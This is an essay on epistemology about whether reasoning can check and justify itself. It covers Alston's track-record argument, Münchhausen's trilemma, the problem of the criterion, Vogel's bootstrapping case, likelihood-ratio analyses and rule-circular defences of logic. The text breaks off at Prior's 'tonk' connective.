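# Can Reason Be Trusted to Correct Its Own Errors?

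## What it means for reason to check itself

Reasoning means forming and revising beliefs by inference from evidence, following rules that people can also examine. People make known kinds of reasoning errors, which they discovered by reasoning. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about whether people can use a way of thinking to show that it is reliable, whether they can use it to find its own mistakes, and what it means to trust it if they can't.

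Most of the difficulty appears when a bookkeeper doubts the total of a column of figures and adds it again with the same arithmetic. If she skipped a line the first time, the second total will probably differ and she will look for the mistake. If she learned as a child that 7 and 8 make 16, adding in the same order repeats the mistake and the totals agree. Her own arithmetic can still expose the error if she changes the order. Adding 7, 8 and 5 from the top gives her 21 (16, then 5 more), but adding from the bottom gives her 20, because she knows that 5 and 8 make 13. She can tell from the mismatch that something is wrong, though not yet which sum is at fault. If a receipt was never entered in the column, adding the figures again will not reveal the omission.

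Arguments about reason often treat three questions as one. The example of a clerk adding columns of figures helps separate them. The first question is whether her arithmetic is reliable, meaning that it produces mostly true beliefs. The second is whether she can find the particular sums she got wrong. The third is whether anything else, such as a calculator or a second clerk, would do better. The answers can vary independently. A clerk who gets 99 columns in 100 right may have no way of finding the one she got wrong, while a clerk who gets a third of them wrong may catch nearly all her errors by adding in both directions. Either might be better at adding than anyone else in the office.

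### Sources of belief and their justification

Reason as a whole has no obvious outside check. Sources of belief are ways of forming beliefs, such as perception, memory, inference and testimony, and some narrower sources are easy to test from outside. For example, we can test a kitchen scale with a bag of sugar of known weight. The philosopher William Alston, whose argument the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* sets out at length, held that perception, introspection, memory and reasoning are basic sources, meaning that every test of one must at some point rely on that same source. An eye test requires someone to see the chart, and a test of reasoning requires an inference from the results to a verdict. Any defence of reason built on such tests is therefore epistemically circular, because it supports a source with premises that come from that source.

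Any effort to prove something about reason already uses reason, as Pfeiffer observes in *The Reasonableness of Reason by Bruce Hauptli*, a review of Hauptli's book. Hauptli tries to avoid this difficulty by asking why people should go on using reason, given their goals. The question is reasonable, but it changes the kind of justification at stake from epistemic to practical. Epistemic justification makes a belief reasonable given the aim of truth, while practical justification concerns the benefits of holding the belief or acting on it. A patient who expects to recover may cope better because of that belief, and so have a practical reason for it even when her scans give her no epistemic one. A sceptic can grant that people do well to rely on their senses and reasoning, but still deny that the resulting beliefs have epistemic justification. Arguing that reasoning is the best option anyone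 has therefore doesn't directly answer the sceptic.

Philosophers also disagree about what epistemic justification depends on. In Littlejohn's formulation, internalists hold that two people who are alike on the inside have justification for exactly the same beliefs (Littlejohn 2025, *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Some internalists take "inside" to mean what a person can access by reflection, while others take it to mean the relevant parts of the person's mental life, accessible or not. Externalists deny that two people who are alike on the inside must have justification for the same beliefs. On the best-known externalist view, reliabilism, a belief is justified if and only if a sufficiently reliable process caused it, and the believer need not know anything about the process.

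Both camps argue from examples. Laurence BonJour imagined Norman, who has a completely reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he or anyone has such a power. This power leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. BonJour thought Norman's belief was clearly unjustified, even though it came from a reliable power. Amia Srinivasan gives an example that supports the other side. Nour, a young British woman of Arab descent, comes away from a friendly dinner convinced that her host is racist against Arabs. She can't recall anything he did that would show it, but he is racist, and she picked up subtle cues without noticing them. Srinivasan thinks that Nour knows her host is racist and that her belief is justified.

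If externalists are right, sound reasoning can give justified beliefs to people who have never thought about its reliability, and no one has to prove that it is reliable first. Internalists can't appeal to reliability alone, because a person whose experiences an evil demon had faked would have the same internal states as an undeceived person but would not form beliefs reliably. Vahid (2017), in *Internalism and externalism in epistemology*, says that externalism plausibly explains why justified beliefs are likely to be true, but that it neglects the subject's own perspective and so misses the force of the sceptical challenge.

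### Degrees of belief

Much of the later argument concerns how confident to be, and it needs a little probability. A prior is the probability that someone gives a claim before a new piece of evidence comes in. Updating is changing that probability in response to the evidence. How far to change it depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Bayes' theorem then comes down to one multiplication:

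posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose the bookkeeper's totals are right nine times in ten, so the prior odds on today's total are 9 to 1. When her first total is right, a second count matches it 95 times in 100. When the first is wrong, the second still matches it 19 times in 100, because she tends to misread the same smudged digit twice. A match therefore has a likelihood ratio of 95/19, or 5, which raises the odds to 45 to 1, and her confidence should rise from 90 per cent to about 98. If the counts disagree, the ratio is 5/81 and her confidence should drop to about 36 per cent. A colleague who works separately from the receipts is a much better check if he matches a correct total just as often but a wrong one only once in 100 times. Agreement with him has a ratio of 95 and should raise her confidence to about 99.9 per cent.

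If a result is equally probable whether a claim is true or false, its likelihood ratio is 1 and it should change nobody's mind. Thomas Reid, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, gave the example of asking a man whether he is honest, since he will say yes either way. Reid thought that using reason to show that reason is reliable was just as useless. Much of the dispute is about whether he was right, or whether reasoning about one's reasoning is sometimes more like a bookkeeper's second count, which can reveal an error in the first.

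### Regress, circle or assumption

The classic argument against every attempt at justification comes from the Pyrrhonists, Greek sceptics who practised suspending judgement. Sextus Empiricus lists five "modes" for inducing this suspension in *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, probably written in the second or third century CE. The biographer Diogenes Laërtius credited them to Agrippa, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus* (2014). Two of the modes raise doubt on the grounds that people disagree and that things appear differently to different observers. The other three are objections to any attempt to settle the doubt, since anyone who offers a proof must either prove that proof in turn, and so on without end, rely on the claim in dispute, or stop at an unproved assumption.

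Sextus works this through for a dispute about something perceived. If we settle it by another perception, that perception needs confirming too. If we settle it by thought, people dispute the conclusions of thought as well. Supporting the thought with further thoughts restarts the regress, and supporting it with perception makes the argument circular.

He is hardest on unproved assumptions. Someone who makes one is no more credible than someone who assumes the opposite. If the assumption is true, assuming it when it needed proof only makes it look suspect, and if it is false, everything built on it is unsound. Besides, if assuming were good enough, one could assume the disputed conclusion directly.

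The German philosopher Hans Albert revived the argument in his *Treatise on Critical Reason* (1968) and called it Münchhausen's trilemma, after the baron who pulled himself and his horse out of a mire by his own hair. Havlík (2025), in *Hans Albert, Münchhausenovo trilema a bootstrapová racionalita*, treats it as a reformulation of a fundamental problem in traditional epistemology. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism*, Comesaña and Klein (2026) lay the ancient version out as premises, roughly as follows:

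1. A justified belief gets its justification either at least partly from other beliefs or without any help from them.
2. No belief is justified without help from other beliefs.
3. So every justified belief belongs to a chain of reasons.
4. Every such chain goes on for ever, contains a circle, or contains an unjustified belief.
5. An endless chain justifies nothing.
6. A circular chain justifies nothing.
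7. A chain that contains an unjustified belief justifies nothing.
8. So no belief is justified.

Given premise 2, step 4 is close to a theorem. If we draw each belief as a dot, with an arrow to the belief that supports it, and follow the arrows, we can only return to a dot we have visited, keep reaching new dots forever, or stop at a dot with no arrow out.

The other premises are less secure, and philosophers have rejected each of 2, 5, 6 and 7. Foundationalists reject premise 2 because they think an experience, which is not itself a belief, can justify a belief. For example, the look of a tomato in good light justifies the belief that a tomato is there, or at least that one seems to see a tomato. They then need to explain why experience has this power, though some of them say there is no deeper explanation. Infinitists accept endless chains of reasons. To the objection that nobody has infinitely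 many beliefs, they reply that it is enough to have further reasons available when someone asks. It remains unclear how any belief in such a chain comes to be justified if each depends on the next for its justification.

Coherentists say that justification belongs to whole systems of beliefs whose members support one another. Comesaña and Klein illustrate the standard objection with two people, one who is reading and believes it and another who is swimming and believes that. If they exchange their entire systems of belief, each system is as coherent as before, yet the reader now believes that she is swimming. Positists, following Wittgenstein, let chains of justification end in beliefs that are neither justified nor unjustified and that every inquiry has to take for granted. The Pyrrhonist replies that needing a belief to begin an inquiry is no evidence that the belief is true.

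### The problem of the criterion

Sextus also argued about tests for truth, and Montaigne took the argument up in the sixteenth century with the image of a wheel. Stated for sources of belief, it has two premises:

1. We can know that a belief from a source is true only if we first know that the source is reliable.
2. We can know that a source is reliable only if we first know that some beliefs from it are true.

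Each kind of knowledge requires the other first. Checking one source with a second does not help, because the first premise applies to the second source too. People have a limited number of sources, so they eventually return to one they have already used.

The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm did more than anyone to revive discussion of the problem. In *The Problem of the Criterion*, Chisholm (1982) borrows Descartes's comparison between sorting apples and sorting beliefs. We can sort good apples from bad because we already know how a good apple looks and tastes. Sorting beliefs requires a method, but methods can also be good or bad, so we have to sort the methods first.

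Chisholm describes two ways to decide which beliefs count as knowledge. Particularists start with cases of knowledge, such as G. E. Moore's "this is a hand", and work out criteria that fit them. Methodists start with a criterion and use it to decide the cases. Locke, a methodist in this sense, held that a belief is a good one if it derives from sense experience. Chisholm objects that this criterion is sweeping and arbitrary, and that Hume's use of it ruled out good beliefs along with bad ones, leaving little beyond knowledge of one's present sensations. He sides with the particularists, who may trust the senses and memory until something about a particular occasion counts against them.

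"We can deal with the problem only by begging the question," Chisholm admits, and he thinks that the sceptic begs it too, by assuming that neither starting point can stand without the other. In support of his own side, he argues that we do know many things. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* objects that this merely restates the particularist's assumption, and the objection seems fair. Chisholm later argued that particularists can at least get on with giving an account of knowledge, which looks like more of a practical reason than an epistemic one. He therefore reaches a standoff with the sceptic, which is less than a defence of reason but also less than the sceptic wanted.

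### From "fallible" to "untrustworthy"

Neither argument relies on the fact that people reason badly. A being that had never made a mistake would face the same regress and the same wheel if someone asked it to justify trusting itself. The worry about error therefore needs a separate argument.

Reasoners are fallible if some of their conclusions are false. It doesn't follow that their reasoning is untrustworthy, meaning that its conclusions don't deserve belief. If a bookkeeper gets one total in ten wrong, each total still deserves 90 per cent confidence before anyone checks it. Chisholm makes the same point about perception. Hallucinations and illusions happen, but it hardly follows that anyone's senses are deceiving them right now.

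The sceptic therefore needs a further principle. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science says that sceptical conclusions generally follow when someone applies a principle about knowledge or reasons to every case and contends that human beings cannot meet it. One candidate is the principle that only certainty is good enough. Albert aimed his trilemma at this demand for certainty, and the trilemma is a very strong argument against it. But people who work with degrees of belief don't demand certainty. In a comment on Worley's *The Problem of the Criterion* (2021), an essay on the forum LessWrong, the user abramdemski complains that talk of "knowledge" tempts readers to think of perfect knowledge, so that failing to solve the problem sounds like falling into complete scepticism. abramdemski also warns that people carry impossibility proofs over from one version of the problem to another.

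A subtler premise is that a source deserves trust only if its users can tell its errors from its successes as they occur. Bad inferences often feel like good ones. Still, someone who knows that nine out of ten totals are right, but can't tell which one is wrong, has reason to be 90 per cent confident in each. The problem is that she reached the nine-in-ten figure by reasoning, which is the source in question.

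That brings back the first premise of the criterion problem, that a source gives knowledge only to people who already know it to be reliable. If this premise is true, the sceptic needs no evidence that reason makes errors. Without it, the lack of an independent proof that reason is reliable does much less to support scepticism. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia's article on Sextus, someone argues that the world will end tomorrow because Nostradamus said so. Seeing that this argument is hopeless doesn't make anyone suspend judgement about whether the world will end tomorrow. Jonathan Barnes replies on Sextus's behalf that one should suspend judgement if the bad argument is the *only* consideration on offer. The sceptic's case therefore depends largely on whether reason has any support besides a circular argument.

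The sceptic could also argue from the human record rather than from principle. People's errors may be so common, or so similar from one check to the next, that a second look has a likelihood ratio close to 1. This is an empirical claim, and it may well hold for only some kinds of question.

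## Testing a source of belief by its own results

People usually decide how far to trust a source by how often it has been right. A weather forecaster's record is easy to check, because anyone can look out of the window the next day. But people can compile a record for perception, memory or reasoning only by using the source they are testing. In *Epistemic Circularity* (1986), William Alston examined what such a record is worth and was mostly optimistic.

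### Alston's track-record argument

Suppose a friend believes that there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, because she seems to see one. Alston goes to the window and sees the goldfinch too. He notes that she formed the belief and that it was true. He does the same for a large and varied sample of perceptual beliefs, and finds that 97 per cent of them were true. His argument then runs:

1. Someone formed the perceptual belief that there was a goldfinch outside the window, and there was.
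2. Someone formed the perceptual belief that there was a tree ahead, and there was.
3. The rest of the sample is similar, and 97 per cent of the beliefs in it were true.
4. So perception is reliable.

Alston counts perception as reliable if the beliefs people form from it, in the situations they normally meet, are or would be generally true, so the conclusion that perception is reliable covers more than its past successes.

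All the obvious ways of checking the first premise use somebody's senses, as an eye test does. Alston imagines an ecology so exact that ecologists could calculate that a goldfinch was at the window, much as astronomers calculated where Neptune was before anyone had seen it. The ecologists would still have built their theory from observations, and they would need more observations to apply it to this garden. Less direct arguments also depend on the senses. People who rely on their senses predict and control events well, and independent observers mostly agree, but people have to look to find out whether a prediction came true and listen to others to find out whether they agree.

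The argument still isn't circular in the ordinary logical sense, because its conclusion, that perception is reliable, is not among its premises, which are about goldfinches and trees. The circularity comes from the situation of the person using the argument. If someone kept asking Alston why he accepts the premise about the goldfinch, he would eventually have to reply that perception is reliable. He assumes this "in practice", as does everyone who trusts their eyes, whether or not they have put it into words. A creature that could detect goldfinches without senses could use the same premises without circularity.

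Alston claims that the argument can justify its conclusion anyway. He supposes that an experience can justify a perceptual belief as long as the person has no strong reason against it. Someone who sees a goldfinch can then be justified in believing that it is there before she has any justified view about perception in general. She can reason by induction from justified premises to the conclusion, giving it support it lacked before. She relies on perception throughout, but she does not have to justify that reliance first.

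Sceptics who use the problem of the criterion will object that an experience can justify a belief only with help from a second justified belief, that such experiences are reliable. Alston replies that this demand leads to a regress. By the same reasoning, the experience and the second belief together would need help from a third belief, that this combination is reliable, and so on. At some point something has to justify a belief without that kind of help, and Alston thinks it arbitrary to rule out experience at the start. The regress shows that the demand has to stop somewhere, but not quite that it has to stop at experience. An opponent can still ask for one extra condition if she can explain why one is enough.

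Even on Alston's view, the argument can't convince anyone who really doubts perception, because that person will doubt the premises too. It also can't give what he calls full reflective justification, which would require a person to argue for every belief she uses to defend perception. He says we can justify any belief we choose, but we can't also justify every belief we rely on to do so, and every belief those rely on in turn.

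Alston later found a more disturbing limit. In a 1993 passage quoted by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he points out that the argument works only if perception is in fact reliable, and that the same argument would work for a crystal ball. If the ball is reliable, a gazer can show that it is by using the ball to check its past answers. People ask about reliability because they want to sort good sources from bad ones, and a test that both would pass doesn't help them. For a while Alston defended relying on perception on practical grounds, which leaves open whether it is reliable.

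In *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?*, Lynch and Silva (2016) adapt the crystal ball example into a disagreement between two people. Susan forms beliefs from her experiences in the normal way. When Sally has an experience of a lake, she believes that there is no lake and that she is in a computer simulation. She always acts as if the lake were there, so she gets by. Sally can also compile a flawless record, full of entries like "I believed that there was no lake, and there was none." Susan realises this and becomes less confident in perception, and Lynch and Silva think that nobody could blame her for it. But on Alston's view, Susan's own record still justifies her original confidence, and she may justifiably believe that it does. She would then be holding back from a belief that she thinks is justified, which does seem blameworthy. They conclude that Alston's view has more serious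 drawbacks than he thought.

### Roxanne's fuel gauge

Jonathan Vogel devised the best-known example in 2000 as an objection to reliabilism. Roxanne's car has a fuel gauge that works perfectly, but she has no evidence about whether it works. In the version in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* (Barnett 2013), she can't see into the tank or remember whether she filled it. On the first day the gauge reads "full", so she believes the tank is full. She can also see that the gauge reads "full", so she concludes that it was right. On the second day it reads a quarter, and she reasons the same way. After ten days she has counted ten successes and no errors, and she infers the gauge is reliable.

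If reliabilism is true, each step seems justified. Her beliefs about the dial come from good eyesight, her beliefs about the tank come from a good gauge, and both deduction and induction are reliable. So her conclusion is justified. Vogel called this procedure bootstrapping. He thought it obvious that nobody could learn in this way that a gauge works, and he inferred that reliabilism is false.

Each step in Roxanne's reasoning is hard to reject. If we accept her belief about the tank on the first day but reject her belief that the gauge was right, we must say that she can justifiably believe that the gauge reads "full" and that the tank is full, but not that the two match. If we reject only her final conclusion, we must say that she can justifiably believe that the gauge has been right ten times out of ten, but not that it is reliable. Titelbaum adds in *Tell Me You Love Me* that blocking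 the induction wouldn't solve the problem, because if Roxanne knew that the gauge was either always right or always wrong, she could deduce from a single reading that it was reliable. Barnett therefore rejects the first step. He thinks that Roxanne isn't justified in believing the gauge about anything until she has some reason to think it reliable.

Bondy's *Epistemic Circularity, Reliabilism, and Transmission Failure* discusses a reliabilist reply that Hilary Kornblith proposed. If Roxanne would treat any gauge this way, she would approve broken gauges as readily as working ones, so her method of testing is unreliable and reliabilists can say that its conclusions are unjustified. If she somehow does this only with gauges that work, her method is reliable, and Kornblith is willing to call her belief justified. Bondy answers that a bad hockey stick is still bad even if a skilled player does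 well with it. He rejects all track records that a source compiles for itself, because the many unreliable sources can compile them too.

That seems right about Roxanne, but it may group too many arguments together. Her entries could never have contradicted the gauge, whereas a person's senses could have contradicted one another over the years that person relied on them.

### Too easy or impossible

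Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the difficulty extends well beyond reliabilism. He asked whether a source can give a person knowledge only if she knows that the source is reliable, and either answer creates a problem.

Suppose the answer is no, so that someone can know that a table is red just because it looks red. She can then apparently deduce, from its look alone, that it is not a white table under red lights. *First Reflections on the Problem of Easy Knowledge* recounts that Cohen thought this a poor answer to give his son. A white table under red lights would have looked the same. Cohen took the ease of the deduction as a sign that she may never have known that the table was red. His later paper *Bootstrapping* extends the problem to views on which experience, rather than reliability, justifies beliefs. These views also let people trust their colour vision without any reason to believe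 it reliable, and so let them build up a record as Roxanne did.

If people must instead know that a source is reliable before they can learn anything from it, the problem of the criterion returns, and scepticism with it. Wright (2011), in *Frictional Coherentism*, observes that since Cohen wrote, philosophers have mostly used "problem of easy knowledge" to mean only the trouble with bootstrapping, though the sceptical trouble is equally part of the dilemma.

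Coherentists try to avoid the problem by saying that a person comes to know about the world and about the reliability of her sources at the same time, once her beliefs about both fit together well enough. James Van Cleve objected that she would still reach this knowledge by the same reasoning as before. Roxanne would still learn that her gauge works by staring at it, and only when she came to know it would change. Van Cleve thinks that philosophers have to choose between bootstrapping and scepticism, and he chooses bootstrapping. Others look for knowledge or trust that nobody has to earn, as Reid did when he held that common sense tells us our faculties are reliable.

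### Banning self-support

Richard Fumerton disagreed with Van Cleve. He wrote in 1995 that nobody can use perception to justify the reliability of perception, or memory to justify the reliability of memory, and that trying to do so is "blatant, indeed pathetic, circularity". Externalism would allow such justifications, which he considered a powerful reason to reject it.

A complete ban has sceptical consequences, though. People have only a few basic sources of belief. If no source may help to support itself, even by way of others, then some sources will have no support at all, and the rest will depend on them. Anyone who thinks this through will find that everything she believes comes, in the end, from sources she has no reason to think reliable. Sosna (2021), in *Epistemic circularity and non-inferential justification*, remarks that this scepticism is hard to tell apart from the problems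 the ban was meant to prevent. The ban itself removes only justified beliefs about reliability. It also threatens ordinary beliefs, such as those about tables and goldfinches, only if a reflective person needs a justified belief that her sources are reliable before she can keep trusting them. Internalists tend to find that requirement plausible, so the ban is especially awkward for them.

Fumerton (2025), in *Easy Knowledge Revisited*, grants that if a method is legitimate, it is natural to wonder why people shouldn't use it to certify itself. He argues that a satisfying answer requires that people gain no further assurance from justifying the belief that they are justified. If he is right, using a method to certify itself may be permissible, but it gives nobody extra reason for confidence.

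Michael Bergmann proposed that a source of belief can be tested by its own results only if it isn't already in doubt. If I suspect that my colour vision is faulty, my suspicion undermines all my beliefs about colours, including those in any record of my past successes, so I can't use that record to restore my trust. If I have no such suspicion, and no reason to have one, I can use my colour beliefs as premises in an argument that my colour vision is reliable. *Epistemic circularity squared?* (2006), a reply to Bergmann, reports his view that people rarely have such doubts and so seldom need a circular argument to remove them.

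This explains why nobody should clear a suspected liar by asking him whether he is truthful, but it explains less about Roxanne, who doesn't doubt her gauge but doesn't know whether it works. Bergmann could say that she *ought* to question it. But anyone thoughtful enough to construct a track-record argument for perception knows that perception might be unreliable. If that is a reason to suspend judgement, then, as Lynch and Silva point out, such arguments are useless to most of the people who would want them.

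Reasoning is a harder case for Bergmann than colour vision, because everyone who has read about human error has some evidence that reasoning is unreliable. That evidence concerns particular kinds of reasoning, such as quick judgements about probability, so it gives grounds to doubt those kinds but not all reasoning. A person who knows she is bad at such judgements can't remove the doubt by making more of them and counting how many seem right.

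### Tests that could have failed

Titelbaum offers a better account of what Roxanne did wrong. He starts from the idea, which he traces through Popper to Francis Bacon, that an investigation can't support a claim it had no chance of undermining. He calls an investigation "no-lose" if a person begins without justification for a claim but knows in advance that she will find nothing against it and that, if the claim is true, she will end up justified in believing it. He thinks no correct theory of justification should allow no-lose investigations, except in a few odd cases such as memory loss.

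He illustrates this with a king who has heard an unreliable rumour that a visiting jester is a great seducer. The king orders the jester, on pain of death, to entertain the court with tales of his conquests. The jester must tell true tales if he has had any conquests, and invent convincing ones if he hasn't. He really is a seducer, so every tale the king hears is true. But the king learns nothing about whether the rumour is true, because he knew he would hear such tales either way.

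Vogel had considered this diagnosis and rejected it, because people know that they are conscious even though their way of knowing it could never give the answer "no". Titelbaum replies that the case doesn't meet his first condition, because nobody first lacks justification for believing that she is conscious and then investigates. Anyone in a position to ask already has that justification.

Likelihood ratios support the same conclusion about Roxanne. She works out how much fuel is in the tank from the gauge, so she is certain to record a match whether the gauge works, sticks or moves at random. Each match therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the combined ratio stays at 1 however many matches she records.

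Roxanne could easily run a better test. As Bondy notes, drivers check their gauges all the time without thinking about it, because they see the needle sink as they drive and rise when they fill the tank. Suppose the needle of a working gauge always sinks on a long drive, and a needle moving at random sinks half the time. If Roxanne's needle sinks on ten long drives out of ten, that favours a working gauge over a random one by about 1,000 to 1. She still relies on the gauge's readings, but she also uses her knowledge that driving uses fuel, which the readings could have conflicted with.

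A source can sometimes provide evidence about its own reliability even without such outside knowledge, if it produces enough beliefs that could conflict. *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* counts it as dogmatic to believe that a witness is reliable solely because she says so, but allows that a listener may judge her by a rich body of her testimony if he does so critically. A long story gives a liar many chances to contradict herself. *Proper bootstrapping* (2013) likewise argues that fairly modest restrictions on self-support are enough to stop arguments like Roxanne's, and that a blanket ban is unwarranted.

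The kind of error matters as much as the number of chances to find it. Barnett imagines Raymond on an island where knights always answer correctly, knaves always answer incorrectly and fools answer at random. Raymond asks a stranger whether he is a knight, hears "yes" and believes him. Barnett is right that Raymond shouldn't simply take his word for it, but the answer is some evidence. Knights and knaves will both say "yes", and a fool will say it half the time. If the three types are equally common, the answer raises the probability that the stranger is a knight from 33 to 40 per cent. If Raymond asks twenty times and hears "yes" every time, the stranger is almost certainly not a fool. But he is still as likely to be a knave as a knight, and asking again won't change that.

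### When two instruments agree

The same thing happens when people check one source against another. Suppose a laboratory has two instruments that answer yes/no questions, and nobody can look up the right answers. If each is right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, both will be right 81 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both wrong 1 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1). With only two possible answers, instruments that are both wrong give the same answer, so they will agree 82 per cent of the time. If one answers at random, they will agree half the time. A shared fault could make them agree every time.

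The technicians put twenty questions to both instruments and get twenty agreements:

| Hypothesis | Chance of agreeing once | Chance of agreeing twenty times in twenty |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, each right 90 per cent of the time | 82% | about 1.9% |
| One is guessing | 50% | about 1 in a million |
| Both share a fault | 100% | 100% |

Twenty agreements therefore favour both instruments being good over one answering at random by about 20,000 to 1, which is (0.82 ÷ 0.5) raised to the twentieth power. Even a technician who initially put the odds at 1,000 to 1 that one of them was answering at random should now put the odds at about 20 to 1 that neither was. The technicians got this strong evidence without checking any answers against the facts.

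However, the same agreements favour a shared fault over two good, independent instruments by about 53 to 1. Instruments that are each wrong a tenth of the time should have disagreed on three or four of the twenty questions, so agreement on all twenty is suspicious. If the technicians had put the odds at 100 to 1 against a shared fault, they should now put them at only about 2 to 1 against, and further agreements would make a shared fault more likely still. Supposing that both instruments are perfect would not help, since perfect instruments would also agree every time and the record would fit both explanations equally well.

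Some philosophers hold that a belief counts as knowledge only if it is "sensitive", meaning that the person would not hold it if it were false. Alvin Goldman suggested in 1999 that people's trust in their eyesight may be sensitive, because unreliable eyesight would err at random, and people would then form masses of inconsistent beliefs and notice that something was wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that eyesight might instead fail systematically, in which case people would go on trusting it.

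Few epistemologists now accept sensitivity as a requirement for knowledge, partly because it implies that people don't always know what follows from things they know. But the difference between random and systematic error doesn't depend on sensitivity, as the example of the two instruments shows. Cross-checking is very good at exposing random error but can miss systematic error completely. To guard against a shared fault, the technicians need instruments that would go wrong for different reasons, and they have to know something about how each one works in order to choose them.

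## Using logic to justify logic and induction to justify induction

Roxanne had to infer something from her ten readings, and the technicians had to work out what twenty agreements meant. Both relied on rules of inference, and anyone who tests those rules has to use rules of inference too. Valid deductive rules never lead from true premises to a false conclusion. The best known is modus ponens, which leads from "it is Monday" and "if it is Monday, the museum is shut" to "the museum is shut". Inductive rules lead from observed cases to unobserved ones, and they can lead to a false conclusion even when the premises are true.

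According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, Richard Braithwaite distinguished in 1953 between two ways in which a defence of a rule can be circular. A premise-circular argument has its conclusion among its premises. A rule-circular argument doesn't, but one of its steps uses the rule it defends. Dogramaci (2010), in *Knowledge of Validity*, gives an example of rule-circularity: Mom says that modus ponens is valid, and if Mom says so, then it is valid, so it is valid. The conclusion isn't among the premises, but deriving it from them requires modus ponens.

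Almost nobody defends premise-circular arguments. Someone who offers one assumes what she was supposed to establish, and she could support any absurdity in the same way. Boghossian (2001), in *Knowledge of Logic*, calls the second defect keeping "bad company". He thinks rule-circular arguments may be less objectionable, because they don't succeed automatically. Someone allowed to use modus ponens still has to find premises from which one use of it yields the conclusion that the rule is valid, and for some rules no such premises might exist.

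### The tortoise who wouldn't infer

In *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), Lewis Carroll imagines a tortoise who accepts two premises from Euclid: (A) things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and (B) two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. The tortoise challenges Achilles to make him accept that the two sides are equal to each other (Z). Achilles asks him to grant a further premise (C), that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The tortoise grants it but still doesn't accept Z, so Achilles asks for another (D), that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Some months later, Achilles has written down a thousand and one steps, and the tortoise expects several million more.

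The tortoise believes every statement of the rule that Achilles offers him, but he never follows the rule. Believing that a rule is valid is different from being disposed to reason by it, and adding beliefs will not produce an inference in someone who refuses to make one. If people had to establish as a further premise that each step was valid before taking it, they would never take any. This is a good reason to reject the sceptic's demand that people justify every rule before using it.

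This isn't yet a reason to trust modus ponens, because a tortoise who refused to use a bad rule could hold out in the same way and would be right to do so.

### A proof of modus ponens and a proof of a fallacy

Logic students learn a proof that modus ponens is valid. It relies on the truth table for "if", which in elementary logic makes "if A then B" false only when A is true and B is false:

| A | B | If A then B |
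|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | false |
| false | true | true |
| false | false | true |

Suppose that A and "if A then B" are both true. By the truth table, if they are both true, then B is true. Concluding from this that B is true is an instance of modus ponens.

Haack (1976), in *The Justification of Deduction*, argued that deduction therefore faces much the same problem as induction. Varzi, in *Deviant Logic, Fuzzy Logic*, a review of Haack's book of that name, sets out her parallel "proof" of a fallacy she called modus morons, which leads from B and "if A then B" to A. Someone who reasons this way will conclude from a wet lawn that it rained, when in fact the sprinkler was on. The proof goes roughly as follows:

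1. Suppose that B and "if A then B" are both true.
2. Then if B is true, "if A then B" is true. Call this whole conditional X.
3. By the truth table, if A is true, then X holds.
4. So A is true.

Step 4 follows from steps 2 and 3 by modus morons. Haack objects that rule-circular proofs don't distinguish good rules from bad ones. If the proof of modus ponens justifies modus ponens, then the proof of modus morons apparently justifies modus morons. Rejecting the second proof because modus morons is invalid relies on the distinction between good and bad rules that the proofs were supposed to establish.

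The truth table is a better test than either proof, at least for people who aren't committed to modus morons alone. Both premises of modus ponens are true only in the top row, where B is true as well. Both premises of modus morons are also true in the third row, where A is false. Someone who uses both rules can see from that row that they conflict, much as the bookkeeper noticed a mistake by adding from the bottom. She still needs some other logic to conclude that modus morons is invalid, so the table won't help her against a sceptic who doubts all logic.

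Michael Dummett had argued in 1973 that deduction and induction differ here, because a proof of a deductive rule only has to explain its validity to people who already accept it, whereas a defence of induction has to persuade. According to Varzi, Haack objected in 1982 that a belief isn't justified just because people already hold it, or else every universal belief would be justified. Boghossian is also unconvinced by Dummett. He doubts that anyone can explain why a basic law of logic is true, unless logical truth is a matter of convention, which he rejects.

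Dogramaci's objection is harder to dismiss, because it uses a rule that sensible people follow. If someone knows that 99.999 per cent of Fs are G and that m is an F, and knows nothing else relevant, she may infer that m is G. This rule is reasonable but not valid. Ringo Starr is a person, and 99.999 per cent of people are not Ringo Starr, but it doesn't follow that Ringo Starr is not Ringo Starr. Dogramaci imagines that Sasha, who hasn't thought of a counterexample like this, tries to prove the rule valid. She takes an arbitrary case in which the premises are true and uses the rule to infer that the conclusion is true. Since the case was arbitrary, she reasons, the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are.

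Sasha's proof has the same structure as the one for modus ponens, but it concludes that a merely good rule is perfect. Dogramaci blames the final generalisation. He thinks Sasha can't generalise from a case she reasoned about with a rule unless she already has reason to believe the rule never fails. If he is right, the standard proof of modus ponens is at best redundant, and our knowledge that the rule is valid must come from somewhere else.

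### Tonk

Boghossian thinks we have to allow some rule-circular justification. If nobody could justify the belief that modus ponens is valid, he argues, then nobody would be entitled to use it, and every conclusion that depends on deduction would be unjustified, including the sceptic's conclusion that logic is unjustified. W. V. Quine had hoped to justify logic through experience instead, by choosing whichever combination of theory and logic best fits observation. Boghossian replies that people would need logic to work out which combination fits best.

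He proposes that some rules are part of what words mean. To have the thought "if it is Monday, the museum is shut", a person must be disposed to reason with "if" in certain ways, presumably including modus ponens. Without that disposition, she would have no thoughts about "if" to justify or doubt. He therefore argues that she may use the rule before she has any argument for it, and may then use it in a circular proof of its own validity.

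This proposal has to deal with "tonk", a connective that Arthur Prior invented in 1960 with two rules:

- from A, infer "A tonk B";
- from "A tonk B", infer B.

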